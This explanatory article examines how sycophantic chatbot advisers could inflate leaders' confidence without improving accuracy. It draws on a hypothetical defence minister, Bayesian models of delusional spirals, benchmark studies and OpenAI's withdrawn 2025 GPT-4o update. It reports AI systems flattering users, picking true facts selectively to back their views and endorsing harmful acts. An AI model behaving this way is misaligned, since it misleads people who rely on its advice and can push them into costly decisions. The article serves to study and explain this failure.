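# Validating AI Advice and the Overconfidence of Leaders

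## What is the worry about leaders and agreeable AI advisers?

An AI adviser is an AI system, usually a chatbot, that someone consults before making a decision. Chatbots often agree with users more than the facts justify, which researchers call sycophancy. An agreeable adviser could make a head of government, a military commander or a company executive more confident in a judgement without improving the judgement. The leader might then pay less attention to people and events that would have exposed a mistake. Greater confidence would change what leaders ask and who they hear from, which would make them more confident again, creating a feedback loop. Nobody has yet shown the whole loop at work in a real leader.

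Bad information matters more when the person receiving it commands an army or a company. An essay on ArcaMax gives the examples of a general who asks whether a division is ready to fight and a chief executive who is weighing a merger: both need facts, and flattery could lead them into dangerous decisions. A version of the worry is older than ChatGPT, since Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argued that machine learning could distort the decisions of autocrats. It is also no longer hypothetical that leaders use chatbots: President Trump reportedly spent hours questioning one, Grok, in December 2025, according to Daily Pakistan's *Did Trump really Ask Grok about ex-Venezuelan President Maduro before His Capture?*

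### The loop, step by step

A hypothetical defence minister is dealing with a neighbouring country that has been stopping fishing boats in a strait both countries claim. She suspects that the neighbour will back down within a week if her navy closes the strait. This is only a hunch, and if pressed for a number she would say 60%.

A leader with a half-formed plan may not want to try it on the chiefs of staff yet, because it could leak or look foolish, so she opens a chatbot instead. The industry analyst Kashyap Kompella acknowledges in TechTarget's *AI sycophancy* that executives need somewhere private to test an argument and that an AI assistant can provide it.

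She types that she is thinking of closing the strait and that the neighbour cannot sustain a long standoff, then asks what would make the plan work. Her framing, meaning the wording of her question and any hints it contains, shows which answer she would like. She could have asked what the neighbour would probably do if she closed the strait, sent escorts with the boats, or went to arbitration, and what evidence would help her choose. Kompella draws the same contrast for a company. A request to "explain why divestment is correct" assumes its conclusion, while a request to assess whether to keep, restructure, partner or sell leaves the decision open.

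The answer supports her hunch and makes it look like analysis prepared by staff. It mentions the neighbour's weak currency and two earlier disputes in which the neighbour gave way, and it adds a timetable. Every statement in it may be true, but it leaves out a third dispute, in which the neighbour did not give way, and a defence treaty with a larger power.

Now she would say 75%. She may have learned a little, if she had not known about the currency. But if she had leaned the other way, the same chatbot might well have given her an equally tidy case for staying in port, and an argument she would have received either way is very weak evidence about the neighbour. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, call this kind of updating circular because the user treats the reply as new evidence for the belief that produced it.

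The next evening, the minister no longer asks whether the plan is sound. She asks how to present it to the cabinet and how to answer the foreign ministry's objections. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) describes a similar cycle in which people with an inflated view of their own abilities are affirmed, ask much the same question and are affirmed again. Her firmer wording may also make the model agree more strongly. "The more emphatic you are, the more sycophantic the model is," the computer scientist Daniel Khashabi told the Associated Press (2026). If that holds for the minister, the confidence she gained from earlier answers has changed how she asks, which makes the model more likely to agree with her again.

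By the end of the week she would say she was 90% confident. At 60% she would have called the ambassador, naval intelligence and a retired admiral who disagrees with her about most things. At 90% those calls seem like a delay, so she speaks to two colleagues who already like the idea. Nobody has hidden the others' views from her, but she hasn't asked for them.

Her higher confidence also leads her to a more drastic decision. At 60% she would have kept a way out, perhaps a partial closure with a quiet channel to the other side. Now that she is at 90%, she announces a full closure on television, with a deadline, which makes it very hard to retreat. If the neighbour sends warships, her mistake will do far more harm than acting on her original hunch would have.

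All of this could happen even if the minister is intelligent and the chatbot isn't malicious. But it could also be interrupted at any step. She might ask a neutral question, the chatbot's answer might include the treaty, or the admiral might ring her.

### Overconfidence and calibration

Overconfidence means being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. Someone who is certain and nearly always right is not overconfident, so the only way to tell is to compare people's claims with what happens. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If someone is well calibrated, the claims they make with 70% confidence come true about 70% of the time.

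Suppose the minister has made ten judgements over two years, such as that a treaty would pass or that a supplier would deliver on time, and was 90% sure of each. If she were well calibrated, about nine would be correct, but she gets about six. With only ten judgements, bad luck can explain some of the gap. But if each had an independent 90% chance of being correct, she would get six or fewer right in only about one in eighty such sets.

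The gap matters because she plans around the number, so she prepares for one failure in ten and gets four in ten. The gap also compounds when a plan depends on several judgements. If a plan needs three separate judgements to hold, it has about a 73% chance of success when each is 90% likely, and about a 22% chance when each is 60% likely.

Calibration is different from knowledge. If she had said 60% for all ten judgements, the same six successes would have made her perfectly calibrated, but she would have known no more about treaties or suppliers. Her calibration is what failed over the strait. She started at 60%, which was about right for someone with her record, and a week of conversation raised her to 90% although the neighbour's intentions had not changed.

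The word "overconfidence" covers several different errors. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), split it into three, which they illustrate mostly with quizzes:

- *Overestimation* is overrating one's own performance. A student thinks she got five questions out of ten right when she got three.
- *Overplacement* is overrating oneself against other people. A student thinks hers was the best score in the class when half the class did better.
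- *Overprecision* is too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers often test for it by asking for a range, such as one that a person is 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. An overprecise person gives ranges that are too narrow, so the true figure falls outside them much more than one time in ten.

The minister overestimates if she expects nine of her ten judgements to come true but fewer do. She overplaces if she wrongly thinks she understands the neighbour better than the foreign ministry does. She is overprecise if she says the standoff will last between four and seven days when it could plausibly last from two days to a year.

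These errors do not always occur together. A leader can be modest about her standing among other leaders and still be far too sure of a date. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when guessing about others. After an unexpectedly hard test, they therefore tend to overestimate their own score but believe they did worse than others. After an unexpectedly easy one, they tend to underestimate their score but believe they did better than others.

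Moore and Healy point out that on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the neighbour will back down, being too sure of having picked the right answer is both overestimation and overprecision. The minister's 90% is an example of this error. Overplacement causes a different problem, since a minister who thinks her own reading is the best available has little reason to telephone the ambassador.

### Where the agreement comes from

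Most chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words should come next. Farrell (2023) writes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that the model's ability to produce right answers relies on the record of how people have answered similar questions before. Many chatbots can also search the web or read documents that a user supplies. Even so, a chatbot may have plenty to offer on the history of blockades but very little on what a neighbouring country's cabinet decided this morning.

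Developers then train the model further on human ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People often give good ratings to replies that agree with them, so the training makes agreement more common. Kompella adds that a user's approval is immediate and easy to measure, whereas it may take months to find out whether the advice led to a good decision.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or favour the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. Researchers do not all agree on what the term covers. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) mentions two who replaced it with "agreeableness bias" between drafts of their paper. For questions of fact, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines it more exactly as giving a user's unsupported assertion more weight than it warrants.

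That formulation is helpful with leaders because some of what a leader tells an AI is good evidence. The minister knows how many of her ships are fit for sea, so the AI's answer should rely on her report. Her remark that the neighbour will back down is only an opinion and deserves much less weight.

Sycophancy differs from validation, which is any response that supports what the user already believes or plans, whether or not it is right. A chatbot that endorses a good plan for good reasons has validated the user, and there is nothing wrong with that. One way to tell the two apart is to present the opposite view and see whether the chatbot supports that too. Batista and Griffiths suggest asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or asking whether they are getting shorter. They write that either question will probably get an affirming reply.

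### Two neighbouring problems

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they produce false statements that look like facts. A sycophantic answer may contain hallucinations, but it doesn't have to. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) separates the two problems in a mathematical model of a conversation. In the model, one chatbot reports only true facts, but picks whichever fact best supports the user's latest opinion. Another makes claims at random, regardless of what the user thinks. The random claims can mislead, but a mistaken belief does not attract further support just because the user has voiced it.

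The difference matters in practice for the minister because an aide who checks every statement in the chatbot's answer would catch a treaty that does not exist, but might not notice that a real one is missing. Moreover, few users go to a chatbot hoping for false information, as the Associated Press' *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* observes, but they may enjoy one that makes them feel better about a wrong choice.

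The other neighbouring problem is deference, a user's habit of accepting an answer because a machine produced it. Deference can push a user in any direction. A deferential minister would drop her plan if her chatbot predicted war. Sycophancy is a property of the answers, whether or not she accepts them. The combination should cause concern because a sycophantic chatbot shifts its answer towards what the minister already believes, and she then defers to her own view as if it were the machine's.

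### The two claims behind the worry

A corrective signal is information that reaches a decision-maker, shows that a belief may be wrong, and is hard to dismiss. Much bad news fails at least one of these conditions. An intelligence report that stays in an official's drawer never reaches the minister. A warning of "some risk" in a briefing does not show her that her belief about the neighbour may be wrong, and she can easily dismiss a newspaper column by an old rival. Warships in the strait would meet all three conditions, but only at a late stage.

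The argument depends on two claims. The first is that validation raises a leader's confidence more than her accuracy. This need not be true, since a leader who is right but too timid may become better calibrated when an adviser backs her, and a supportive answer can contain facts that improve her judgement. The second is that corrective feedback doesn't reach the leader, or that she ignores it.

Validation from an AI could inflate a leader's confidence even in an organization that corrects mistakes well. A chief executive might talk himself into an acquisition with a chatbot's help. The board would then ask for the figures, the auditors would find the target company's debts, and the deal would fall through. His overconfidence would have lasted a month and cost the company some legal fees.

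Leaders can also go uncorrected when no AI is involved. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a theory of how this happens to dictators. Repression reduces the immediate threat to the regime but raises what the dictator stands to lose later, so he puts more emphasis on loyalty than on competence when he chooses subordinates. This leaves him in an informational bubble and raises the chance of a disastrous policy. An AI adviser that gave him an unwelcome answer might then be his only remaining source of correction.

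The feedback loop links the two claims causally, because the confidence a leader gains from validation is one reason corrective signals stop reaching them. The minister did not consult the admiral because she was already 90% confident. Proving separately that chatbots inflate confidence and that leaders hear too little disagreement would not show that the first makes the second worse.

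## How can agreement raise confidence without raising accuracy?

The minister's confidence rose from 60% to 90% in a week. Two mathematical models published in 2026 show that someone can become that confident without vanity or wishful thinking, though either could also explain the minister's rise. She only has to be wrong about how her adviser chooses what to tell her.

### Bayes' rule

Both models describe a user who follows Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to change a belief when new evidence arrives. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A belief of 60% has odds of 1.5 (60 divided by 40), a belief of 75% has odds of 3, and a belief of 90% has odds of 9. Then:

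new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the minister learns that the neighbour's two largest warships have gone into dry dock, and that this is three times as likely if the neighbour means to back down as if it doesn't. Her odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of about 82%. News that was equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves her at 60%.

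The ratio depends on how the evidence reached the minister. If an aide picks a past dispute at random and finds that the neighbour gave way, she learns something about the neighbour. If the aide keeps reading until he finds a dispute in which the neighbour gave way, she learns almost nothing, because he would probably have found one whatever the neighbour is like. The dispute is real in both cases, but a minister who doesn't know that the aide was searching will use the ratio for a random pick and become more confident than she should.

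### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths treat sycophancy as a fault of this kind. Their user assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses. She picks one at random, in proportion to how strongly she believes it, then tells it to the adviser and asks for more evidence.

An unbiased adviser ignores a leader's guess and reports examples from the world. After enough examples, the leader will favour whichever of her hypotheses best predicts what the world produces, even if none is exactly right. A sycophantic adviser instead gives her the sort of example that would turn up if her guess were true. She takes it for an ordinary observation and updates on it by Bayes' rule.

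The derivation of what happens to her on average uses P(h) for her belief in a hypothesis h before the reply, and P(d | h) for the probability of an example d if h is true.

1. She voices some hypothesis g with probability P(g), and the adviser then produces the example d with probability P(d | g). Adding up over every g she might have voiced gives the overall probability of d, which is Σ P(d | g) P(g).
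2. When she sees d, Bayes' rule changes her belief in h to P(d | h) P(h) ÷ Σ P(d | g) P(g).
3. To find her average belief after the reply, multiply each of these possible beliefs by the probability of the example that leads to it. That probability is the same sum that appears under the division sign, so the two cancel and leave P(d | h) P(h).
4. Adding up over all possible examples gives P(h), because the probabilities of all the examples under h add up to 1.

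Her average belief after the reply is therefore exactly the belief she started with.

Suppose the minister is 60% confident that the neighbour is the sort that backs down. A past dispute has a 3/5 chance of ending with the neighbour giving way if she is right, and a 2/5 chance if she is wrong. Six times in ten she tells the chatbot that the neighbour will back down, and four times in ten she says it won't. A sycophantic chatbot then gives her a dispute in which the neighbour gave way with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, which raises her confidence to 69%. The other 48% of the time it gives her a dispute in which the neighbour didn't give way, which lowers her confidence to 50%. Her average confidence across these outcomes is still 60%.

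With an unbiased adviser, the average would rise to 61.5% if the neighbour is the sort that backs down and fall to 57.7% if it isn't. These steps are small, but they go in the right direction and add up. With the sycophantic adviser, the average stays at 60% either way, because the adviser's answers don't depend on what the neighbour is like.

An individual can still become certain. If the minister sticks to one guess, she receives examples drawn from that guess, and the reasoning that would have led her to the truth with unbiased data leads her to her own guess instead. Choosing a new guess each round doesn't prevent this, because each example usually strengthens her belief in the guess that produced it and makes her more likely to voice that guess again. In the long run, her examples look as if someone had picked one hypothesis at random at the start, weighted by her initial beliefs, and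 drawn every example from it.

So if a hundred ministers each start out 60% confident that the neighbour will back down, about sixty will end up almost certain that it will and about forty almost certain that it won't. Their average confidence is still 60%. Suppose neighbours like this one do back down six times in ten. Before consulting the chatbot, every minister would have bet on the neighbour backing down and been right 60% of the time. Afterwards they are right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), even though they are almost certain every time.

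The model's result doesn't depend on the user preferring flattering evidence or ignoring awkward facts. Batista and Griffiths also tested the model's prediction on people trying to discover a rule about numbers. But the model is an extreme description of a real adviser, because its sycophantic adviser gets no information from the world. A chatbot that knows some history and can search the news will sometimes tell the minister something true that she didn't want to hear.

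### A conversation in rounds

The model by Chandra and colleagues allows for that by mixing honest replies with sycophantic ones. It concerns a single yes-or-no question, and each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The adviser privately collects some facts that bear on the question. In the simulations there are two.
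3. The adviser chooses a reply. An impartial reply reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic reply is whichever claim will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic. An adviser with a rate of 0 is wholly impartial, and one with a rate of 1 always says whatever best supports the user. The adviser doesn't know the right answer and isn't trying to lead her to a particular one. In the basic version, the user is naive, meaning she takes every reply to be impartial.

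Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user reaches 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. They chose 99% to represent the confidence at which someone might act dangerously on a false belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

The user starts at 50%. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the right answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the wrong one, so its likelihood ratio is 3/5 divided by 2/5, or 1.5. One confirmation therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5 and one contradiction divides them by 1.5. Only the difference between the number of confirmations and the number of contradictions matters:

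| Confirmations minus contradictions | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 92% |
| 11 | 86.5 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

Each fact is weak evidence because it points the wrong way two times in five. Even so, twelve confirmations in a row are enough to take someone from complete uncertainty to more than 99% confidence. The minister, who started at 60%, needs only five to reach 92%.

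Honest evidence of the same quality takes much longer to make a user confident. An impartial adviser gives three facts in five that point to the truth and two that point away, for an average gain of one fifth of a step per round. Gaining the twelve steps needed for 99% confidence therefore takes 60 rounds on average. An adviser that always agrees brings the user to 99% confidence in about 17 rounds on average, but the answer is wrong half the time. A user who judged advisers by how quickly they settled her doubts would choose the one that always agrees.

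Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1. Very few users spiralled with an impartial adviser, but half did with a fully sycophantic one, because the first opinion a user voiced was equally likely to be right or wrong and the replies usually reinforced it. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate of spirals was significantly higher than with an impartial adviser. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model with 50 rounds per conversation and found that 44.5% of naive users spiralled at a sycophancy rate of 0.8.

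In the simulations, the adviser that makes random claims caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero. The model's rules imply that if conversations could go on indefinitely, about 9% of users would reach 99% confidence in the false answer when half of all replies were random, compared with about 31% when half were sycophantic.

Chandra and colleagues chose the starting belief, the strength of the facts and the length of the conversation arbitrarily. They report that other values change how many spirals occur but not the pattern. So the percentages aren't forecasts for chatbot users, let alone for ministers.

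### True facts, chosen selectively

In the simulations, stopping the adviser from making things up is only a partial remedy. An adviser that selects among true facts causes far fewer spirals than one that can invent them, but still more than an impartial adviser.

An adviser who can choose between two facts has two chances to find one that supports the minister's opinion. If her opinion is wrong, a fact picked at random will support it 40% of the time. At least one of two facts will support it 64% of the time, and the selective adviser will pick that one. The minister still treats it as a random fact, so she gives it a ratio of 1.5 when the correct ratio is much lower.

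The following rates come from calculating with the model's rules, again for a naive user and with no limit on the number of rounds. They show how many users ever reach 99% confidence in the false answer:

| Sycophantic replies | Adviser may invent facts | Adviser reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
| All | 50% | 15% |

Truthfulness clearly helps in this model, but much of the benefit depends on the adviser having only two facts to choose from, a number Chandra and colleagues picked to keep the simulation simple. With ten facts, at least one would support a wrong opinion more than 99% of the time, so a truthful adviser could agree almost as freely as a dishonest one. An adviser on a dispute between two countries would have far more than ten facts to choose from.

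### A user who suspects the adviser

In the other remedy that Chandra and colleagues tested, the user knows that the adviser may be sycophantic. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply, she updates both her answer to the question and her estimate of the rate. If the adviser supports her whatever view she expresses, she raises that estimate and gives its replies less weight.

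Suspicion protects users very well in the model. PPC Land notes that the chart of spirals among suspicious users needs an axis that goes up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. Konigsberg's shorter conversations produced spirals in fewer than 0.2% of cases. At sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, an adviser that may invent facts still causes significantly more spirals than an impartial one. The rate of spirals declines from 0.6 upwards because constant agreement is easy to detect.

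For suspicious users, an adviser that selects true facts is more dangerous than one that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selection is harder to detect. An adviser limited to true facts sometimes has none that support the user's view, so it must contradict the user, and those contradictions make it look impartial.

Someone who knows an adviser's strategy can still be misled by it. Chandra and colleagues compare this result to Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics often illustrated with a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and that the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without more evidence, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor then introduces a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the test works, but a flagged defendant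 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60.

The judge in this example holds accurate beliefs throughout, and similar accuracy limits the danger to the suspicious user. If her picture of the adviser is right, she can reach 99% confidence in a false answer in no more than about one conversation in a hundred, on average across the sycophancy rates she considers possible. This is because someone with accurate beliefs is wrong only about 1% of the time when she is 99% confident. The users who spiral half the time are "ideal Bayesians", as the paper's title puts it, only in the sense that they do the arithmetic correctly. They start from a false assumption about who they are talking to.

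Suspicion also has a drawback. A user who realizes that her adviser nearly always agrees will ignore it and stay close to 50%, so she avoids a false belief but learns nothing about the question. Real people may not reason as she does. Chandra and colleagues note that Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was living in a false universe, eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy, but his delusion kept growing.

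### How well the assumptions fit a leader with a staff

The main caveat in The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* is that the model reduces complex beliefs to one yes-or-no question and assumes an idealised reasoner. Some of the questions a leader faces are close to yes-or-no, such as whether the neighbour will back down within a week or whether a merger will pay for itself. But the minister must also choose among a full closure, a partial one, escorts and arbitration. Batista and Griffiths allow any number of hypotheses, so more options don't remove the problem. A more serious mismatch is that both models keep the right answer fixed, whereas the neighbour may change its plans in response to her actions.

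Another assumption probably makes the models understate how much confidence rises. Their users voice opinions in proportion to their beliefs, so a minister who is 60% confident in a plan would argue against it in four conversations out of ten. A real minister is more likely to ask about the plan she prefers every time, and a fully sycophantic adviser would then always agree with her.

The sycophancy rate is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading chatbots. The study behind that estimate found sycophancy in 58% of interactions, but *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, from Tech Policy Press, explains that this included cases in which a chatbot gave way to a user who was right. Batista and Griffiths report that chatbots in the same study switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in about 15% of cases. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot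 selects facts to please someone. The rate may also vary, since Penn State reports that chatbots can become more agreeable during long conversations when they store details about the user.

#### Does each answer count as fresh evidence?

Both models assume that the user treats every answer as new, independent information. There is some evidence that professionals make this mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites a study of radiologists who failed to allow for the overlap between an AI's prediction and what they had already seen themselves. The same radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, which would slow a spiral.

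An experiment by Kovach and colleagues suggests that agreement adds little confidence once people are moderately sure. They showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI then said whether the person was more likely to be over 21 or not, and participants could revise their estimates. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, agreement from the AI barely changed the estimates of people who were already more than about 62% sure that someone was over 21. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, one confirmation would raise a 62% estimate to 71%. Disagreement from the AI had a much larger effect, even on people who had been almost certain.

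If leaders responded like this, a chatbot that only agreed with them would soon stop making them more confident, and one that disagreed could do a lot of good. But unlike in the minister's week, the AI's answers in the experiment didn't depend on the participants' opinions, came without reasons, and each addressed a new question. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when someone hears a sixth well-written argument for the same plan. Participants also varied a lot around the average, and fewer than half individually passed the test for a point beyond which agreement stopped mattering.

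Flattering answers may also contain useful information. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that advice from a measurably sycophantic chatbot moved people's choices away from their initial leanings on average, whereas a spiral would have reinforced those leanings.

Some evidence from real conversations supports the idea of a loop in which the user and the chatbot influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs in which users expressed delusions. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs significantly better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. However, these conversations were about sentient chatbots and mystical theories, and a minister discussing a naval blockade may react differently.

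#### What a staff adds

The assumption that fits a leader worst is that she hears only from the chatbot, since a minister also has briefings, intelligence reports and colleagues. One way to include them is to treat the sycophancy rate as the share of all her information that comes from agreeable sources. If she hears nine honest, randomly chosen facts for each reply from a fully sycophantic chatbot, she is like the naive user at a rate of 0.1, who has about a 3% chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false answer. A good staff therefore protects her, but if she listens to it less and hears only one honest fact for each such reply, the chance rises to about 31%.

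The effect of contrary evidence also depends on how confident she already is. Suppose she receives an intelligence report that is ten times as likely if the neighbour will stand firm as if it will not. If she were 60% confident, the report would lower her confidence to 13%. If she had started at 50% and then received twelve confirmations, it would lower her confidence only from 99.2% to 93%, and she would probably go ahead.

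*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models how an adviser's feedback and outside evidence affect a user's belief. The user naturally tends to return to a stable view, but feedback also acts on her belief, with a strength equal to the adviser's tendency to echo her multiplied by her liking for flattery. If the feedback is weak, an initial lean fades. Above a threshold, the lean grows until she settles into a near-certainty that is hard to leave. Strong, genuine evidence can still reverse her belief, but its effect depends on how much weight she gives to the source. If the adviser picks the evidence to match her opinion, it adds to the feedback. Ghosh and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the mathematics, so the model can't be used to estimate how strong a report would need to be to reverse a real minister's belief.

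A leader's staff may also adopt the leader's mistake. Konigsberg extended the model by Chandra and colleagues by adding a second conversation, where the user talks for ten rounds with a listener who assumes she is an ordinary honest source. When the user's chatbot had always been sycophantic, the listener ended up on average 11 percentage points less confident in the truth than when it had been impartial. The loss was nearly as large when the user was suspicious of her chatbot. Konigsberg attributes this to suspicious users expressing moderate-sounding views that raise no alarm, but the listener in the model never discounts what anyone says. A simpler explanation is that a user who has learned to ignore her chatbot has little knowledge to pass on, and the measure also counts that missing knowledge as a loss.

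Konigsberg's model ends with the listener, but in a ministry the conversation would continue. An aide who heard the minister's view might later repeat it to her as his own. She would then have two sources that agreed with her, the chatbot and the aide, but both would have got the idea from her.

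## Do AI advisers tell people what they want to hear?

How badly a chatbot could mislead the minister depends on how often its answers follow her opinion rather than the evidence. In all the main recent tests, chatbots tended to side with the user, but the strength of this tendency varied, partly because the tests measured different kinds of agreement.

### Chatbots compared with people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots approve of what a user has done or plans to do. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three sets of messages:

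- 3,027 general requests for advice.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. In every case the forum had voted that they were.
- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or forging a supervisor's signature.

Each model's endorsement rate is the share of its replies that approved of the user's action, counting only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. On the general requests, people's rate was 39% and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models approved in 51% of cases on the Reddit posts and 47% on the harmful acts.

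The most quoted result is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* explains that this figure covers the general requests and the Reddit posts. It must be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase on zero is meaningless. So on general advice, about 87% of the models' clear verdicts were favourable.

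The Reddit posts probably exaggerate the bias. Cheng and colleagues picked posts that the forum had condemned, so any mistake a chatbot made would favour the user, even if it was just bad at judging disputes. The rates also leave out the majority of replies, which gave no clear verdict. The median model gave a clear verdict on 885 of the general requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements. Explicit approval therefore made up about one in ten of all replies to the harmful statements. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

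The comparison with humans also depends on which humans are chosen. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that their human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. Strangers and columnists have little to lose by being blunt. A minister's staff may be more careful, so a chatbot that flatters more than Reddit users do might still flatter her less than her own staff do.

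Users may not notice the approval, because chatbots rarely state it directly. In an example from Stanford, a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but suggested it came from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Participants in the experiments rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective.

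### Arguments for one side

The minister's chatbot mentioned two disputes that supported her and left out one that didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann tested for this kind of selection. For each of 30 decisions, such as how to divide money between a savings account and the stock market, they wrote two opening messages from users leaning in opposite directions. They sent all 60 messages to 54 models from eight companies and counted the points for and against the user's leaning in each reply.

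Every model gave more points in favour on average. Since each model received both versions of every message, a bias toward one answer can't explain this.

A chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann had set up to resemble ChatGPT gave 62% of its points in support of the user in full conversations with participants. If an impartial adviser would have split its points evenly, an adviser would be expected to reach 62% by choosing about a quarter of its points to please the user and the rest impartially. This is roughly a sycophancy rate of 0.24 in the model by Chandra and colleagues, well below the 50% to 70% that they cite. The comparison is loose because people weigh arguments by more than their number.

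Conlon and Schwardmann also compared models by release date. The first few were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has risen only slightly since 2024, and that rise could easily be due to chance. Even if it continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as a version that the researchers had told to build up users' confidence. Their paper dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

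### Agreement takes several forms

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, set up four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. The default version had no special instructions, and the other two had mild or strong instructions to support the user.

| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
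|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Clears both parties when each tells the same dispute from their own side | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Has the right answer after repeated challenges | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |

All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test in which the user expressed no opinion. The instructions left the model's knowledge almost unchanged, but they had a large effect on whether it kept to a correct answer when a user argued for a wrong one.

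A model can be fairly firm about facts but easily swayed in its feedback on someone's work. When users questioned an answer or suggested a wrong one, even the strongly sycophantic version made an incorrect change in no more than about 15% of cases. But when a user said "I really like" an argument, a poem or a piece of mathematics, the default version's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed any difference. The figure was 2% when the user claimed to dislike the work. If the same holds for the minister, her chatbot might correct her on a treaty's date but praise a plan because she likes it.

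### How training rewards agreement

Naveed and Fain cite evidence that the human ratings developers use in training can favour agreeable answers even when those answers are no more truthful. But training doesn't reward users' approval alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. After training a model on examples of ideal answers, the company has it write answers to a prompt, scores them, and updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

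The weight on each signal can decide which answer wins. Suppose one answer to the minister mentions the neighbour's defence treaty and scores 9 out of 10 for accuracy but 5 for how much users like it. Another leaves out the treaty and scores 7 for accuracy and 9 for liking. If accuracy counts for 80%, the first answer wins by 8.2 to 7.4. If the two signals count equally, the second wins by 8 to 7, even if nobody wanted a flattering chatbot.

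A chatbot that helps with whatever the user asks will often accept the assumptions in the question, which makes the problem worse. The default version in Naveed and Fain's tests accepted them about half the time. Users often want this. Someone who asks how to get to the airport by noon doesn't want to discuss whether to travel. But it is risky when the minister asks how to make the closure work.

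Many chatbots also store details about a user between conversations. OpenAI found that this memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general. If a chatbot has stored the minister's view that the strait should be closed, even a carefully neutral question might not hide her preference.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

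The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern. OpenAI relied on the favourable results despite the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

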